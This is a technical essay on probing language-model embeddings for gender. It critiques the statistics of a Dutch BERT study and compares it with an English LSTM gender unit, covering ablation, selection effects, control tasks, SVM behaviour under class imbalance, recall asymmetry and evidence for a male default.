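Removing dimension 211 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, which seems small. Whether this is surprising depends on how much accuracy a dimension that reaches 77% on its own should add. The separation δ in the earlier formula, accuracy = Φ(δ/2), gives an estimate.

Suppose that the dimensions are normally distributed and independent within each class, and that each is measured in units of its own within-class standard deviation. Dimension j then has separation δⱼ, and the best linear classifier gives it a weight of δⱼ. In the resulting weighted sum, the class means are Σδⱼ² apart and the standard deviation is √(Σδⱼ²). Dividing the first by the second gives

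δ_total = √(Σδⱼ²), or δ_total² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₇₆₈².

Squared separations therefore add up. An accuracy of 92% with all dimensions corresponds to a separation of 2.81, whose square is 7.90. An accuracy of 77% with one dimension corresponds to a separation of 1.48, whose square is 2.18. Removing that dimension leaves a squared separation of 7.90 − 2.18 = 5.72, and so a separation of 2.39. The predicted accuracy is then about 88%, but the Dutch classifier stayed above 92%.

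For the LSTM, the same calculation predicts that removing a unit with 90% accuracy on its own would lower the classifier's accuracy from 93% to about 77%. The classifier's actual accuracy without the unit was below 90%, which is consistent with the prediction.

The most natural explanation for the small Dutch drop is that other dimensions duplicate the information in dimension 211. If two dimensions are each 77% accurate and both have higher values for male words, how much a classifier gains from using both depends on their correlation within each class, meaning whether they tend to be unusually high or low for the same words.

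| Correlation within each class | Accuracy with both | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93.0% | 16.0 points |
| 0 | 85.2% | 8.2 points |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 0.6 points |

At a correlation of 0.9, the two dimensions produce nearly the same errors, so the second adds almost no information. When the correlation is negative, the second adds more because its errors tend to cancel those of the first.

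However, a shortage of training words could also make the drop small. If 768 independent dimensions were each right only 56% of the time, the best weighted sum of them would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But a real classifier has to estimate its 768 weights from examples of about 50 training words, so it may fall well short of what the embeddings allow. If the embeddings allowed 99% accuracy, removing an independent dimension that is 77% accurate on its own would lower the best possible accuracy by only 0.4 points, and a classifier that reached just 92% for lack of training words might hardly change. Measuring the correlations between dimension 211 and the others would show how much they duplicate it.

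The data are also coarse, because a common word with 200 occurrences makes up 2% of the examples. Misclassifying two more such words would produce the predicted drop of about four points. Comparing the two classifiers on the same words removes some, but not all, of this noise.

The 77% figure may overstate how accurately dimension 211 predicts gender. If its true accuracy were 70%, removing it should still lower the accuracy using all dimensions to about 90%. The lack of a drop would therefore still need an explanation, though a weaker one would be enough.

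### The highest of 768 scores is partly luck

Dimension 211 has the highest score of the 768 dimensions, and the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by chance. Even if no dimension had gender information, some would score above 50% by chance, and the highest score could be well above it.

The size of this effect depends on how many examples are effectively independent. In the worst case, only the 62 words are independent, and the accuracy of a pure-noise dimension on held-out words has the standard deviation of 6.4 points calculated earlier. The highest of 768 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 768 independent pure-noise dimensions would average 50 + 3.2 × 6.4, or about 70% accuracy. If all 9,968 examples were independent, it would average only 51.6%.

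The result is worse if the same words also determine the cut-off. The average noise dimension would then score about 60%, and the best of 768 about 74%. The best would reach 77% in roughly one scan in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with held-out words. This matters because Klein and colleagues do not say which words they used to score the single dimensions.

The true inflation is probably smaller than this. Dimensions are correlated, so the scan has fewer than 768 independent chances of finding a high score by luck. If there were effectively only 100, the best noise score on held-out words would average about 66%. The occurrences of a word also differ from one another, which brings the accuracy of a noise dimension closer to 50%. The full classifier's 92% on new words also shows that the female and male vectors differ, so they must differ in some individual dimensions. Dimension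 211 probably carries gender information, but its true accuracy may be several points below 77%.

The LSTM's gender unit is less open to this objection. The LSTM's embeddings have 650 dimensions, according to the thesis. If the researchers had chosen and scored the unit on the same 33 or so test words, the best of 650 noise dimensions would score about 77% on average, well below the 90% they found. The real figure could be higher, because this estimate treats the test words as independent and they are not. But removing the gender unit also made the classifier worse, which would not happen with a noise dimension that had scored well by chance.

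The full classifiers avoid this problem in both studies because they do not involve choosing a dimension. Selection slightly raises the 77% score for one dimension but not the 92% score for all 768, so the gap between them is more likely to be too small than too large.

### Separating selection from luck

The simplest remedy is to choose the dimension on some words and score it on others. With five folds, a researcher would fit all 768 probes on the training words of each fold, pick the best, and record its accuracy only on the held-out words. If the dimensions were pure noise, the average score would be about 50%, however many dimensions were compared. Comparing the chosen dimensions across folds also shows whether the choice is stable. If dimension 211 was best in all five folds, it would be a much better candidate for a gender unit than if a different dimension was best in each.

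Another option is to measure how high the best score can get by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire scan and records the best score, perhaps a thousand times. If the best score with the real labels beats 990 of 1,000 shuffled best scores, chance alone would produce a score that high about 1% of the time. Because every repetition uses the actual embeddings, the test accounts for correlated dimensions and for differences between occurrences.

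The labels have to be shuffled by word, so that all 200 occurrences of *moeder* receive the same new label. Shuffling the 9,968 rows individually would treat them as independent, and the best shuffled score would be close to 52%, so almost any dimension would seem significant. For the Dutch list, randomly deciding whether to swap the labels within each pair would be even better. Each shuffled dataset would then still have one female and one male word for royalty, for marriage and for each family relation. The 31 pairs allow about two billion combinations of swaps.

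Hewitt and Liang (2019) also assigned random labels to whole words in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. They probed ELMo, an early contextual model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so a probe could succeed only by recognising individual words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

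| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score nearly the same on the real task. The control task shows that the neural network could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. The linear probe can also memorise a good deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right even though they have no pattern to learn.

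Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. But it adds little when test words are absent from the training data. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test examples whose words appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. With words grouped by fold, that share is zero, so the limit is chance accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the ideal model for a control task memorises words and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar ones.

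The full Dutch classifier would therefore score about 50% on a control task, whatever the embeddings contained. This would confirm that the training and test folds share no words, but would add no information about gender. A control task is more useful for the single-dimension scan, because the best of 768 scores can be high by chance, even on held-out words. The relevant control is the best score from a whole scan with random labels, which is the shuffling test described above.

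More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state, copied from a language model's written reasoning, helps the model answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that position is no longer enough to tell successes from failures. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

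Shuffling labels within a word would not work for gender, because every occurrence of *moeder* has the same label. The nearest equivalent is swapping labels within pairs, which tests whether a dimension separates women from men better than it separates two arbitrary groups with the same mix of relatives, royals and titles.

### Why the studies might disagree

The contrast between the LSTM and the Dutch BERT has no obvious explanation because the models differ in so many ways. The LSTM is a recurrent network, while BERT is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The LSTM study used fixed embeddings, which the model also uses to score each possible next word, while the Dutch study used contextual vectors from the last layer. The languages and training texts also differ, and only the Dutch model splits words into pieces. There are three LSTMs but only one Dutch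 model, so it is unknown whether a second training run of the Dutch model would also lack a gender unit.

The tests also differ. The 82 English pairs come from 39 basic pairs, and the rest are capitalised or plural forms, such as *King* and *kings*. Van der Wal and colleagues do not say whether they kept forms of the same word together in their 80/20 split. If they did not, the classifier may have trained on *king* and been tested on *Kings*, whose vectors are probably similar. This could raise the accuracy of both the full classifier and the gender unit. Klein and colleagues kept occurrences of the same word together, at least for the full classifier, so their 92% may reflect a harder test than the LSTM's 93%.

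Van der Wal's thesis repeats the experiment on the fixed input embeddings of two English Transformers, a BERT model and a small version of Pythia. Unlike the LSTM, neither model has a single dimension that beats all the others combined. High accuracy requires up to 10% of the dimensions, or about 50 of the 512 in one model and 80 of the 768 in the other. Van der Wal concludes that gender is still local in these models, but less so than in the LSTM.

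| | English LSTM | Dutch BERT | English BERT and Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings tested | fixed | contextual | fixed |
| Text read in training, including repeats | 3.6 billion words | about 8 billion words | 262 and 300 billion tokens |
| Splits words into pieces | no | yes | yes |
| Dominant gender unit | yes | no | no |

The English Transformers have fixed embeddings and no gender unit, so a model can lack one without being trained on Dutch or using contextual vectors. Training on hundreds of billions of words isn't necessary either, because the Dutch model processed only about 8 billion. All the models without a gender unit still share three features: they are Transformers, they split words into pieces, and they processed more text than the LSTM, although the Dutch model's text was the same 21 million words repeated many times.

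This makes the architecture a plausible cause, but the evidence is limited. The cause could also differ between models. Contextual vectors might spread gender across dimensions in the Dutch model, while the amount of training text might do so in the English ones. Van der Wal also warns against a direct comparison because the word lists, embedding sizes and treatment of capital letters differ. Probing itself may affect the scores too, since a probe can recognise individual words more easily in some vectors than in others. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

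A next step that needs little compute would be to run the scan on the Dutch model's own fixed input embeddings. The architecture, language and training text would stay the same, so a dominant dimension there would suggest that the contextual layers are why the published result lacks one. If none appeared, training an LSTM on the same Dutch books, with the same word pieces, would test the effect of the architecture more directly.

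## Measuring recall separately for female and male words

A dimension may identify one gender's words better than the other's. Accuracy can't show this because it combines the two classes, so Klein and colleagues also computed recall for each class from their single-dimension probes. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the probe labels correctly. Recall depends on the probe's cut-off between the classes as well as on the dimension, and on a weak dimension even a small difference in class size can move the cut-off a long way.

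### Recall in a confusion table

A confusion table shows, for each class, how many examples the probe gave each label. The class sizes below come from the Dutch data, and the other counts are invented.

| | Labelled male | Labelled female | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,170 male examples | 4,136 | 1,034 | 80% |
| 4,798 female examples | 1,919 | 2,879 | 60% |

The probe classifies 4,136 + 2,879 = 7,015 of 9,968 examples correctly, an accuracy of 70.4%. Accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by class size, so very different pairs of recalls can produce the same accuracy. For example, a probe that identifies 52% of the male examples and 52% of the female ones has an accuracy of 52%. A probe that labels every example male also has an accuracy of about 52% (5,170/9,968, or 51.9%), but its male recall is 100% and its female recall is 0%.

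### Why male recall does not measure male information

Male recall doesn't measure how much information a dimension has about male words, and the same is true of female recall and female words. Because there are only two labels, the probe labels every male word it misses as female, so a male recall of 80% means that it labels 20% of male words female. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015) points out that only two of the four counts in a confusion table are independent once the class sizes are known.

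Neither recall means much without the other. A probe that ignores its input and labels a random 10% of the examples female has a female recall of about 10% and a male recall of about 90%, although it has no information about gender. The two recalls of any such probe add up to about 100%, whatever share of the examples it labels female. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% is therefore a better sign of information than either recall alone. In the table above, it is 40 points.

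Moving the cut-off also raises recall for one gender and lowers it for the other, without any change in the dimension itself. With a separation δ of 1.48, recall is 77% for both classes when the cut-off is halfway between the means. Moving the cut-off one standard deviation towards the female mean raises male recall to 96% and lowers female recall to 40%. A claim that a dimension favours one gender therefore needs a justification for the choice of cut-off.

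### A useless dimension labels every word male

If a dimension has no gender information, the best weight w is zero and the score is just the offset b. For b between −1 and 1, each male example has a hinge loss of 1 − b and each female example has a loss of 1 + b. The total is

5,170(1 − b) + 4,798(1 + b) = 9,968 − 372b.

Moving b towards +1 lowers the total loss, because there are 372 more male examples than female ones. At b = 1 the male examples have no loss and each female example has a loss of 2, for a total of 9,596. Raising b further would only increase the loss on the female examples. The SVM's solution is therefore b = 1, which labels every word male. If the female class were larger, the solution would be b = −1, and every word would be labelled female.

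This is an instance of a general result about the hinge loss, which the statistician Yi Lin set out in *Support Vector Machines and the Bayes Rule in Classification* (Lin, 2002). Consider all examples with the same value on a dimension, and let p be the share of them that are male. If they receive a score s between −1 and 1, their average loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

This is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at one end, which is s = 1 if p is above one half and s = −1 if p is below. An SVM free to choose any score for each value would therefore learn only which class is more common at that value, and would give the same score at p = 0.519 as at p = 0.99. On a useless dimension p is 0.519 everywhere, so the score is +1 everywhere.

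Labelling every word male is the most accurate choice on such a dimension, and logistic regression would make that choice. The resulting male recall of 100% would not show that the language model has learned something about men.

### Weak dimensions also favour the larger class

A linear SVM can also give every word the same label when a dimension does have some information about gender. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine*, give a condition for the weights to be nonzero when the classes are unequal in size. For a single dimension with these class sizes, if male values are higher on average, the weight is positive only if the male mean is still above the female mean after removing the 372 highest male values, which makes the classes equal in size. The highest male values do not help because those examples are already far enough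 on the correct side to have no loss.

For a normal distribution, removing the top 7.2% of values lowers the mean by about 0.15 standard deviations. The SVM therefore labels every word male if δ is below about 0.15. The table gives the recalls for some larger and smaller separations, assuming normal classes with equal spread, no w²/2 term and enough data to ignore sampling error. It also gives the recalls at the most accurate cut-off, the Bayes cut-off.

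| Separation δ | SVM: male recall | SVM: female recall | Bayes: male recall | Bayes: female recall | Both recalls with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 78.7% | 24.3% | 52.0% |
| 0.2 | 70.2% | 37.0% | 68.2% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| 0.3 | 65.9% | 45.7% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.6% | 54.0% | 65.5% | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 66.5% | 71.7% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| 1.48 | 78.5% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |

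These dimensions are perfectly symmetric between male and female words, but at δ = 0.3 male recall is 20 points higher than female recall, only because 51.9% of the examples are male. Male recall is highest, at 100%, when the dimension carries the least information. As the dimension becomes more informative, male recall falls to about 66% before rising, while female recall rises throughout.

The Bayes cut-off is at the point where the two bell curves cross after each has been multiplied by the size of its class. This is

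ln(5,170/4,798)/δ = 0.075/δ

standard deviations from the midpoint, towards the female mean. The shift is 0.05 standard deviations at δ = 1.48, 0.25 at δ = 0.3 and 0.75 at δ = 0.1. A weak dimension provides little evidence about any one word, so the slight advantage of guessing "male" outweighs it over a wide range of values.

The SVM is close to the Bayes cut-off from about δ = 0.3 upwards, but on very weak dimensions it ignores the input. This behaviour depends on the ordinary hinge loss. Logistic regression would find the Bayes cut-off under these assumptions, and LinearSVC, with its squared penalties, would come very close to it on weak dimensions. Whichever version Klein and colleagues used, male recall would be higher than female recall on weak dimensions.

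Kotłowski and Dembczyński saw the fallback in simulations. They generated examples with two normally distributed inputs, drew the labels from a logistic model and fitted linear SVMs to up to 2,000 examples. In some runs with unequal classes, the fitted SVM had zero weights and an offset of 1 or −1. They stress that the software was working correctly and that this solution was the true minimum of the loss.

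Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, attribute the fallback to severe class imbalance. The same calculation for other class sizes shows that how severe the imbalance has to be depends on the separation.

| Larger class : smaller class | Fallback below δ of | Accuracy at that δ with equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 51.9 : 48.1 (Dutch data) | 0.15 | 53% |
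| 60 : 40 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 75 : 25 | 1.09 | 71% |
| 90 : 10 | 1.70 | 80% |

If the classes were split 90 to 10, the SVM would assign every word to the larger class, even on a dimension that could classify 80% of words correctly in balanced data. The Dutch classes are nearly equal in size, so this affects only very weak dimensions, but there may be many of those among the 768 scanned.

Cross-validation can complicate the pattern. With GroupKFold, a test fold might contain 1,200 male and 794 female examples, leaving 3,970 male and 4,004 female examples for training. The fallback label would then switch to female, so a useless dimension would have 0% male recall in that fold and 100% in folds with more male than female training examples. If the switch happened in one fold of five, average recall would be 80% for male words and 20% for female words, which could easily be mistaken for a weak signal.

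### A dimension that responds only to some female words

A real asymmetry can produce the same kind of result. For example, a dimension might be high for 40% of the female examples, perhaps those of family words, and close to zero for the remaining female examples and all the male ones. There are 5,170 male examples and 2,879 female ones near zero, so the SVM labels that whole region male. It labels the high values female because they all come from female examples. Male recall is then 100% and female recall is 40%.

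In this case, the model encodes something specific to 40% of the female words. The dimension encodes nothing specific to male words, and responds to them exactly as it does to the other 60% of female words, with values near zero. Male recall is high only because most words near zero are male, so the probe labels words there as male.

Precision helps distinguish this dimension from a weak symmetric one. Female precision is the share of words labelled female that are female, whereas female recall is the share of female words that are labelled female. For the invented confusion table at the start, female precision is 2,879/(2,879 + 1,034), or 73.6%. On the dimension that responds to some female words, it is 100%. On a symmetric dimension with δ = 0.3, it is 55%, barely better than the 48.1% that random labelling would achieve, although female recall is similar (46% against 40%).

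When Gurnee and colleagues probe single units, they interpret high precision with low recall as a sign that a unit may represent something narrower than the property they had in mind, such as French nouns rather than French. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader or responds to several unrelated things. Their main score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), because they care more about the class with the property than the class without it. F1 is less suitable for comparing two genders because a probe that labels every word male has an F1 of 0.68 if male is the target class and 0 if female is.

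Precision has a limit as a diagnostic, because it follows from the two recalls and the class sizes:

female precision = 4,798 R_F / (4,798 R_F + 5,170(1 − R_M)),

where R_F and R_M are female and male recall. Two dimensions with the same pair of recalls therefore always have the same precision, however different they are. The symmetric dimension with δ = 1.48 and a misplaced cut-off had recalls of 96% and 40%. A dimension that responds to 40% of female examples and 4% of male ones would have the same recalls, and so the same female precision of 90%.

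Separate histograms of the female and male values would distinguish the two dimensions. For the symmetric dimension, each histogram has one peak, and the peaks are in different places. For the other, the female histogram has two peaks, one of which coincides with the main male peak. Labelling the points by word would also show whether the high values belong to a recognisable group, such as mothers and daughters, or to a few unrelated words.

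### Removing the effect of class size

The most direct remedy is to give the two classes equal total weight during training. Each mistake on a female example then counts 5,170/4,798, or 1.08, times as much as the same mistake on a male one. In *Support Vector Machines for Classification in Nonstandard Situations*, Lin, Lee and Wahba (2002) prove what such weights do when the classifier is free to choose any score. If L_F and L_M are the weights on female and male examples, the classifier labels a value male when the male share p exceeds

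L_F/(L_F + L_M).

When all examples have equal weight, the probe labels a value male only if more than half of the words at that value are male. Giving the two classes equal total weight raises this threshold to 5,170/9,968, or 51.9%, the share of male words in the whole dataset. On a symmetric dimension with δ = 0.3, both recalls then become 56.0%.

Lin and colleagues designed their method for cases where the class sizes in the training data differ from those in the population of interest, or where some mistakes are more serious than others. In their simulation, 40% of the training examples were positive, compared with 10% of the population, and missing a positive example counted twice as much as a false alarm. The standard SVM's boundary was close to the best one for the training sample, while the weighted SVM's was close to the best one for the population. For gender, it's hard to say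 what the right population would be. The Dutch class sizes result from the choice of words and the cap of 200 occurrences per word, and there is no reason for the cut-off to reflect either.

Each gender has 31 words, but the number of examples per gender is unequal. Weighting each example by one over its word's number of occurrences would therefore also balance the classes, and it would stop common words from dominating the fit. The drawback is that the three occurrences of *peetmoeder* would together count as much as the 200 of *moeder*.

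Equal weights do not determine which label the probe predicts on a completely useless dimension. If the class means are exactly equal, every offset from −1 to 1 gives the same loss, and the software may return any of them. *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* (Burges and Crisp, 1999) works out when an SVM has more than one solution of this kind. In real data the sample means almost always differ slightly, but on a useless dimension the resulting label or cut-off still depends on chance.

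Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, corrects the score but does not move the cut-off. A probe that labels every word male gets 50%, as a useless probe should. An SVM that gives every word the same label on a dimension with δ = 0.1 also gets 50%, even though a cut-off halfway between the means would get 52%. Kotłowski and Dembczyński tune the cut-off on separate data after training, which normally solves this problem but cannot help once the weight is zero, because every word then has the same score. With only one dimension, however, a researcher can skip the SVM and choose the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy directly from that dimension's values, using one set of words to choose it and another to score it.

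The AUC needs no cut-off, but unlike recall at a fixed false-positive rate, it does not show whether a dimension is symmetric. To measure this recall for each gender, the researcher sets the cut-off so that, say, 5% of male examples are labelled female, and records female recall. The researcher then moves the cut-off so that 5% of female examples are labelled male, and records male recall. The table compares two symmetric dimensions with the one that responds to 40% of female examples, assuming that the values near zero have the same spread for both genders.

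| | Symmetric, δ = 0.3 | Symmetric, δ = 0.74 | High for 40% of female examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM recall, male / female | 66% / 46% | 68% / 61% | 100% / 40% |
| Female precision | 55% | 64% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Female recall when 5% of male examples are labelled female | 9% | 18% | 43% |
| Male recall when 5% of female examples are labelled male | 9% | 18% | 8% |

The last two dimensions have the same AUC, but only the third has a large gap between the two fixed-rate recalls. The first dimension is symmetric, yet its SVM recalls differ by 20 points, so they are misleading there.

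A rate of 5% may be too strict for the Dutch data. A male word with 200 occurrences makes up 3.9% of the male examples, so one or two unusual words could determine the cut-off. A rate of 20% would be more stable, and averaging the occurrences of each word first would prevent common words from having extra influence.

Another check is to make the female class larger by randomly removing 717 male examples. This leaves 4,453 male examples and reverses the original class ratio. If a dimension's recall asymmetry came from class size, it should reverse too. At δ = 0.3, female recall would become 66% and male recall 46%, and a probe on a useless dimension would label every word female. The dimension that is high for 40% of female examples would keep its male recall of 100% and female recall of 40%, because male examples would still outnumber female ones near zero.

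The check can fail for a dimension that responds to very few female words. If fewer than about 7% of female examples had high values, which is roughly the share that two common words make up, the remaining female examples would outnumber the male ones near zero. The SVM would then label everything female, and a real signal limited to a few words would look like an effect of class size. The histograms would still show the small second peak.

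## Clustering dimensions by recall and interpreting the asymmetry

A scan of the Dutch model gives two recalls for each of its 768 dimensions, or 1,536 numbers per checkpoint. To summarise them, Klein and colleagues clustered the dimensions with K-means and compared the clusters' average recalls. They concluded that male acts as a default in the model, while female is encoded as something more specific. The clustering adds little to this conclusion, which mostly depends on how one interprets high male recall.

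### How K-means groups recall values

K-means divides values into k groups, where k is chosen in advance. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each value to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its group. It repeats the last two steps until no value changes group.

Suppose twelve dimensions have female recalls of 2, 4, 5, 8, 30, 34, 38, 41, 55, 60, 70 and 74%. The table shows the method with k = 3 and starting centres of 4, 34 and 41.

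| Round | Centres | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 34, 41 | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 30, 34 | 38, 41, 55, 60, 70, 74 |
| 2 | 4.75, 32, 56.3 | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 30, 34, 38, 41 | 55, 60, 70, 74 |
| 3 | 4.75, 35.75, 64.75 | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 30, 34, 38, 41 | 55, 60, 70, 74 |

The method is meant to minimise the sum of squared distances between the values and their centres, which is 318 here, but it can stop at a much worse grouping. Starting from 4, 5 and 41, it ends with the groups {2, 4}, {5, 8} and everything else, for a sum of 1,988. The scikit-learn documentation therefore suggests running it several times. Because each dimension has only one number, a better option is to use a fast algorithm that finds the best grouping exactly. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) reviews several.

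They also note that when K-means groups single numbers, the best groups are always non-overlapping intervals. In the example, it cut the recall scale at about 20% and 50%. Two dimensions in the same group have similar recall but may have nothing else in common. For example, one could identify words like "mother" and "daughter" while the other identifies "queen" and "duchess".

K-means also returns k groups even if the data contain no distinct groups. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, calls this a false suggestion of success. Dividing 768 dimensions into 30 clusters puts an average of about 26 dimensions in each. If the recalls were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each cluster would just cover a range of about 3 percentage points.

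### What the Dutch study reports

Klein and colleagues report using K-means to find 30 groups of dimensions with similar recall, and they show each group's average female and male recall at epoch 50. They do not say whether they clustered on female recall, male recall or both, or whether they included other checkpoints. If they clustered on female and male recall separately, the two heatmaps show different groups of dimensions. They give no reason for choosing 30 groups and report no test of whether the groups are stable.

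The main finding is that male recall is high across many dimensions, while female recall varies widely, from below 0.1 in several dimensions to a maximum of 0.74. The researchers infer that information about male words is spread fairly evenly over the embedding, while information about female words is concentrated in fewer dimensions. They therefore reject the idea that male and female are opposite ends of one scale, and describe male as a "diffuse, unmarked default".

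In linguistics, the "unmarked" form is the one speakers use when they signal nothing special, such as *verpleger* as opposed to *verpleegster*. An embedding could work similarly, with some dimensions signalling that a word is female and the absence of that signal meaning that it is male.

This interpretation combines two claims, that male is the default when there is no female signal and that male information is spread over many dimensions. The first could be true even if the model encoded no male information, but the second requires male words to differ from other words on those dimensions. High male recall cannot establish either claim, because a two-label probe labels as male everything it does not label as female.

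### Evidence for a male default

The closest parallel is the English LSTM, whose gender unit mainly separates female words from the rest, while its other dimensions mainly separate male words. Van der Wal and colleagues found this by measuring each word's distance to the decision boundaries of two classifiers, one using only the gender unit and one excluding it. The result supports both claims, at least for that model. Class size probably doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the word pairs make the two classes about equal and the unit is a strong predictor.

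The training text has a similar asymmetry. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often gendered words occur near the names of occupations, and compared this with the share of women and men in each job. The frequency of female words correlated more strongly with these shares (−0.23) than the frequency of male words did (0.12). The signs differ because the two kinds of words indicate opposite genders. They relate the asymmetry to the "male-as-norm" pattern, in which male words are used more generally and female words more specifically.

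Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a male default in the predictions of an LSTM with the same design and training text. They split each prediction into the contributions of particular words and the model's intercepts, the constants it adds whatever the input. Each test sentence mentioned two people and then a pronoun, as in "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The intercepts alone favoured *he* in every sentence. The full model needed strong evidence to predict *she*. It preferred *he* only 1.2% of the time when both people were unambiguously female, but 84.6% of the time when both had stereotypically female jobs.

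Part of this preference is in the output layer, where the intercept is 7.75 for *he* and 6.09 for *she*. With everything else equal, this difference of 1.66 makes *he* about 5.3 times as likely (e^1.66). *He* was nearly four times as frequent in the training text, so frequency could account for most of that gap. But frequency doesn't explain defaults in general, because the same LSTM treats singular as the default for verbs even though the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent as the singular ones.

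An informal experiment suggests a similar default in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The blog post *Micro-experiment* traces the internal features (patterns of activity that researchers have extracted and labelled) that led the model to complete "Mary was a young" with *woman* and "John was a young" with *man*. Gender features supplied 73.8% of the measured contribution to *woman*, but only 28.8% of that to *man*. Slightly suppressing the female features changed *woman* to *man*, but suppressing the male features much more strongly did not produce a female noun.

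This result comes from one pair of prompts, and the author was unsure whether the percentages were the best measure. A quick check in other languages showed a male default in German and French and a female default in Spanish. But the German prompt already had a masculine ending, and the author suspected a similar problem with the Spanish one.

Translation models also respond differently to the two genders. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) gave three English-to-Italian models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was *he* or *she*. The models gave the profession the correct gender in both sentences for only 6% to 38% of the pairs. Most of these successes (62% to 82%) involved professions stereotypically held by women, so *he* overrode a female stereotype more often than *she* overrode a male one. The models' attention, which controls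 how much each word draws on the others, responded more diffusely to masculine pronouns than to feminine ones. Klein and colleagues cite this as a similar asymmetry, but attention patterns do not show how gender is spread over the dimensions of an embedding.

In *The Unheard Alternative*, a study of speech translation, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) deleted the parts of a recording that most influenced the gender of a translated word. Deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of feminine French forms to masculine, while the rate of change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. A masculine default would explain this difference, but Conti and colleagues call that explanation a conjecture, and the two rates were closer in models with another architecture.

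The asymmetry may also depend on the layer. In most of the models tested in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), female signals for some occupations peaked in the middle layers and collapsed near the output, while male signals persisted throughout. Klein and colleagues examined only the last layer, so they could have missed female information that is easier to read earlier in the model.

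Their own test of professions gives mixed evidence for a male default. They placed professions in sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and scored each profession's vector along the gender direction of the full classifier. The table restates the results for professions without a feminine suffix as the share that scored as female.

| | Male subject | Female subject |
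|---|---|---|
| Professions with more men | 7% | 9% |
| Professions with more women | 60% | 60% |

The gender of the person in the sentence made almost no difference to the scores, which followed the profession's stereotype. Most professions with more women scored as female even when the sentence was about a man, whereas a general male default would have made them score as male. The scores still lean somewhat towards male, since the stereotype prevailed in 60% of cases for these professions and over 90% for the others. But this lean could come partly from the scoring, because the score Klein and colleagues define leaves out the classifier's offset b, which shifts the dividing line between female and male.

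Most of this evidence concerns which gender a model predicts when the cues are weak. Only the LSTM comparison directly addresses how female and male information is divided among dimensions, and it comes from a model with a dominant gender unit, which the Dutch model lacks.

### Class size as a rival explanation

Female recall varies widely across the Dutch dimensions and male recall is high on almost all of them, but this could happen even if every dimension encoded female and male words symmetrically. As the previous section showed, a probe on a weak dimension favours the larger class, which here is male (5,170 of the 9,968 examples). If symmetric dimensions had separations δ from 0 to 1.4, female recall would range from 0 to 74%, while male recall would never fall below about 65%.

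| Reported result | Male as a default | Class size |
|---|---|---|
| Male recall is high on many dimensions | Male information is diffuse, or male is what remains without a female signal | Probes on weak dimensions label most words male |
| Female recall is below 0.1 on several dimensions | These dimensions have no female information | These dimensions have almost no gender information |
| Female recall reaches at most 0.74 | Female information is limited to a few dimensions | The best dimensions are symmetric, with male recall of about 77% |

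The class-size explanation doesn't require each useless dimension to have exactly equal class means. If all 9,968 examples were independent, chance differences between the means would be so small that an SVM would label every word male on practically all useless dimensions. If the occurrences of each word were identical, chance differences would be larger, but about 40% of useless dimensions would still have a separation below 0.15, where the SVM labels everything male. Most of the others would have male recall of 65% to 70% and female recall of 37% to 55%, at least on the words used for fitting. (This assumes normally distributed values and weights each word by its number of occurrences.)

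The LSTM's intercepts and a Dutch probe's offset can both favour male regardless of the input. The LSTM learned its intercepts from its training text, so they are evidence about the model, whereas the probe's offset also depends on the arbitrary class sizes in the researchers' sample.

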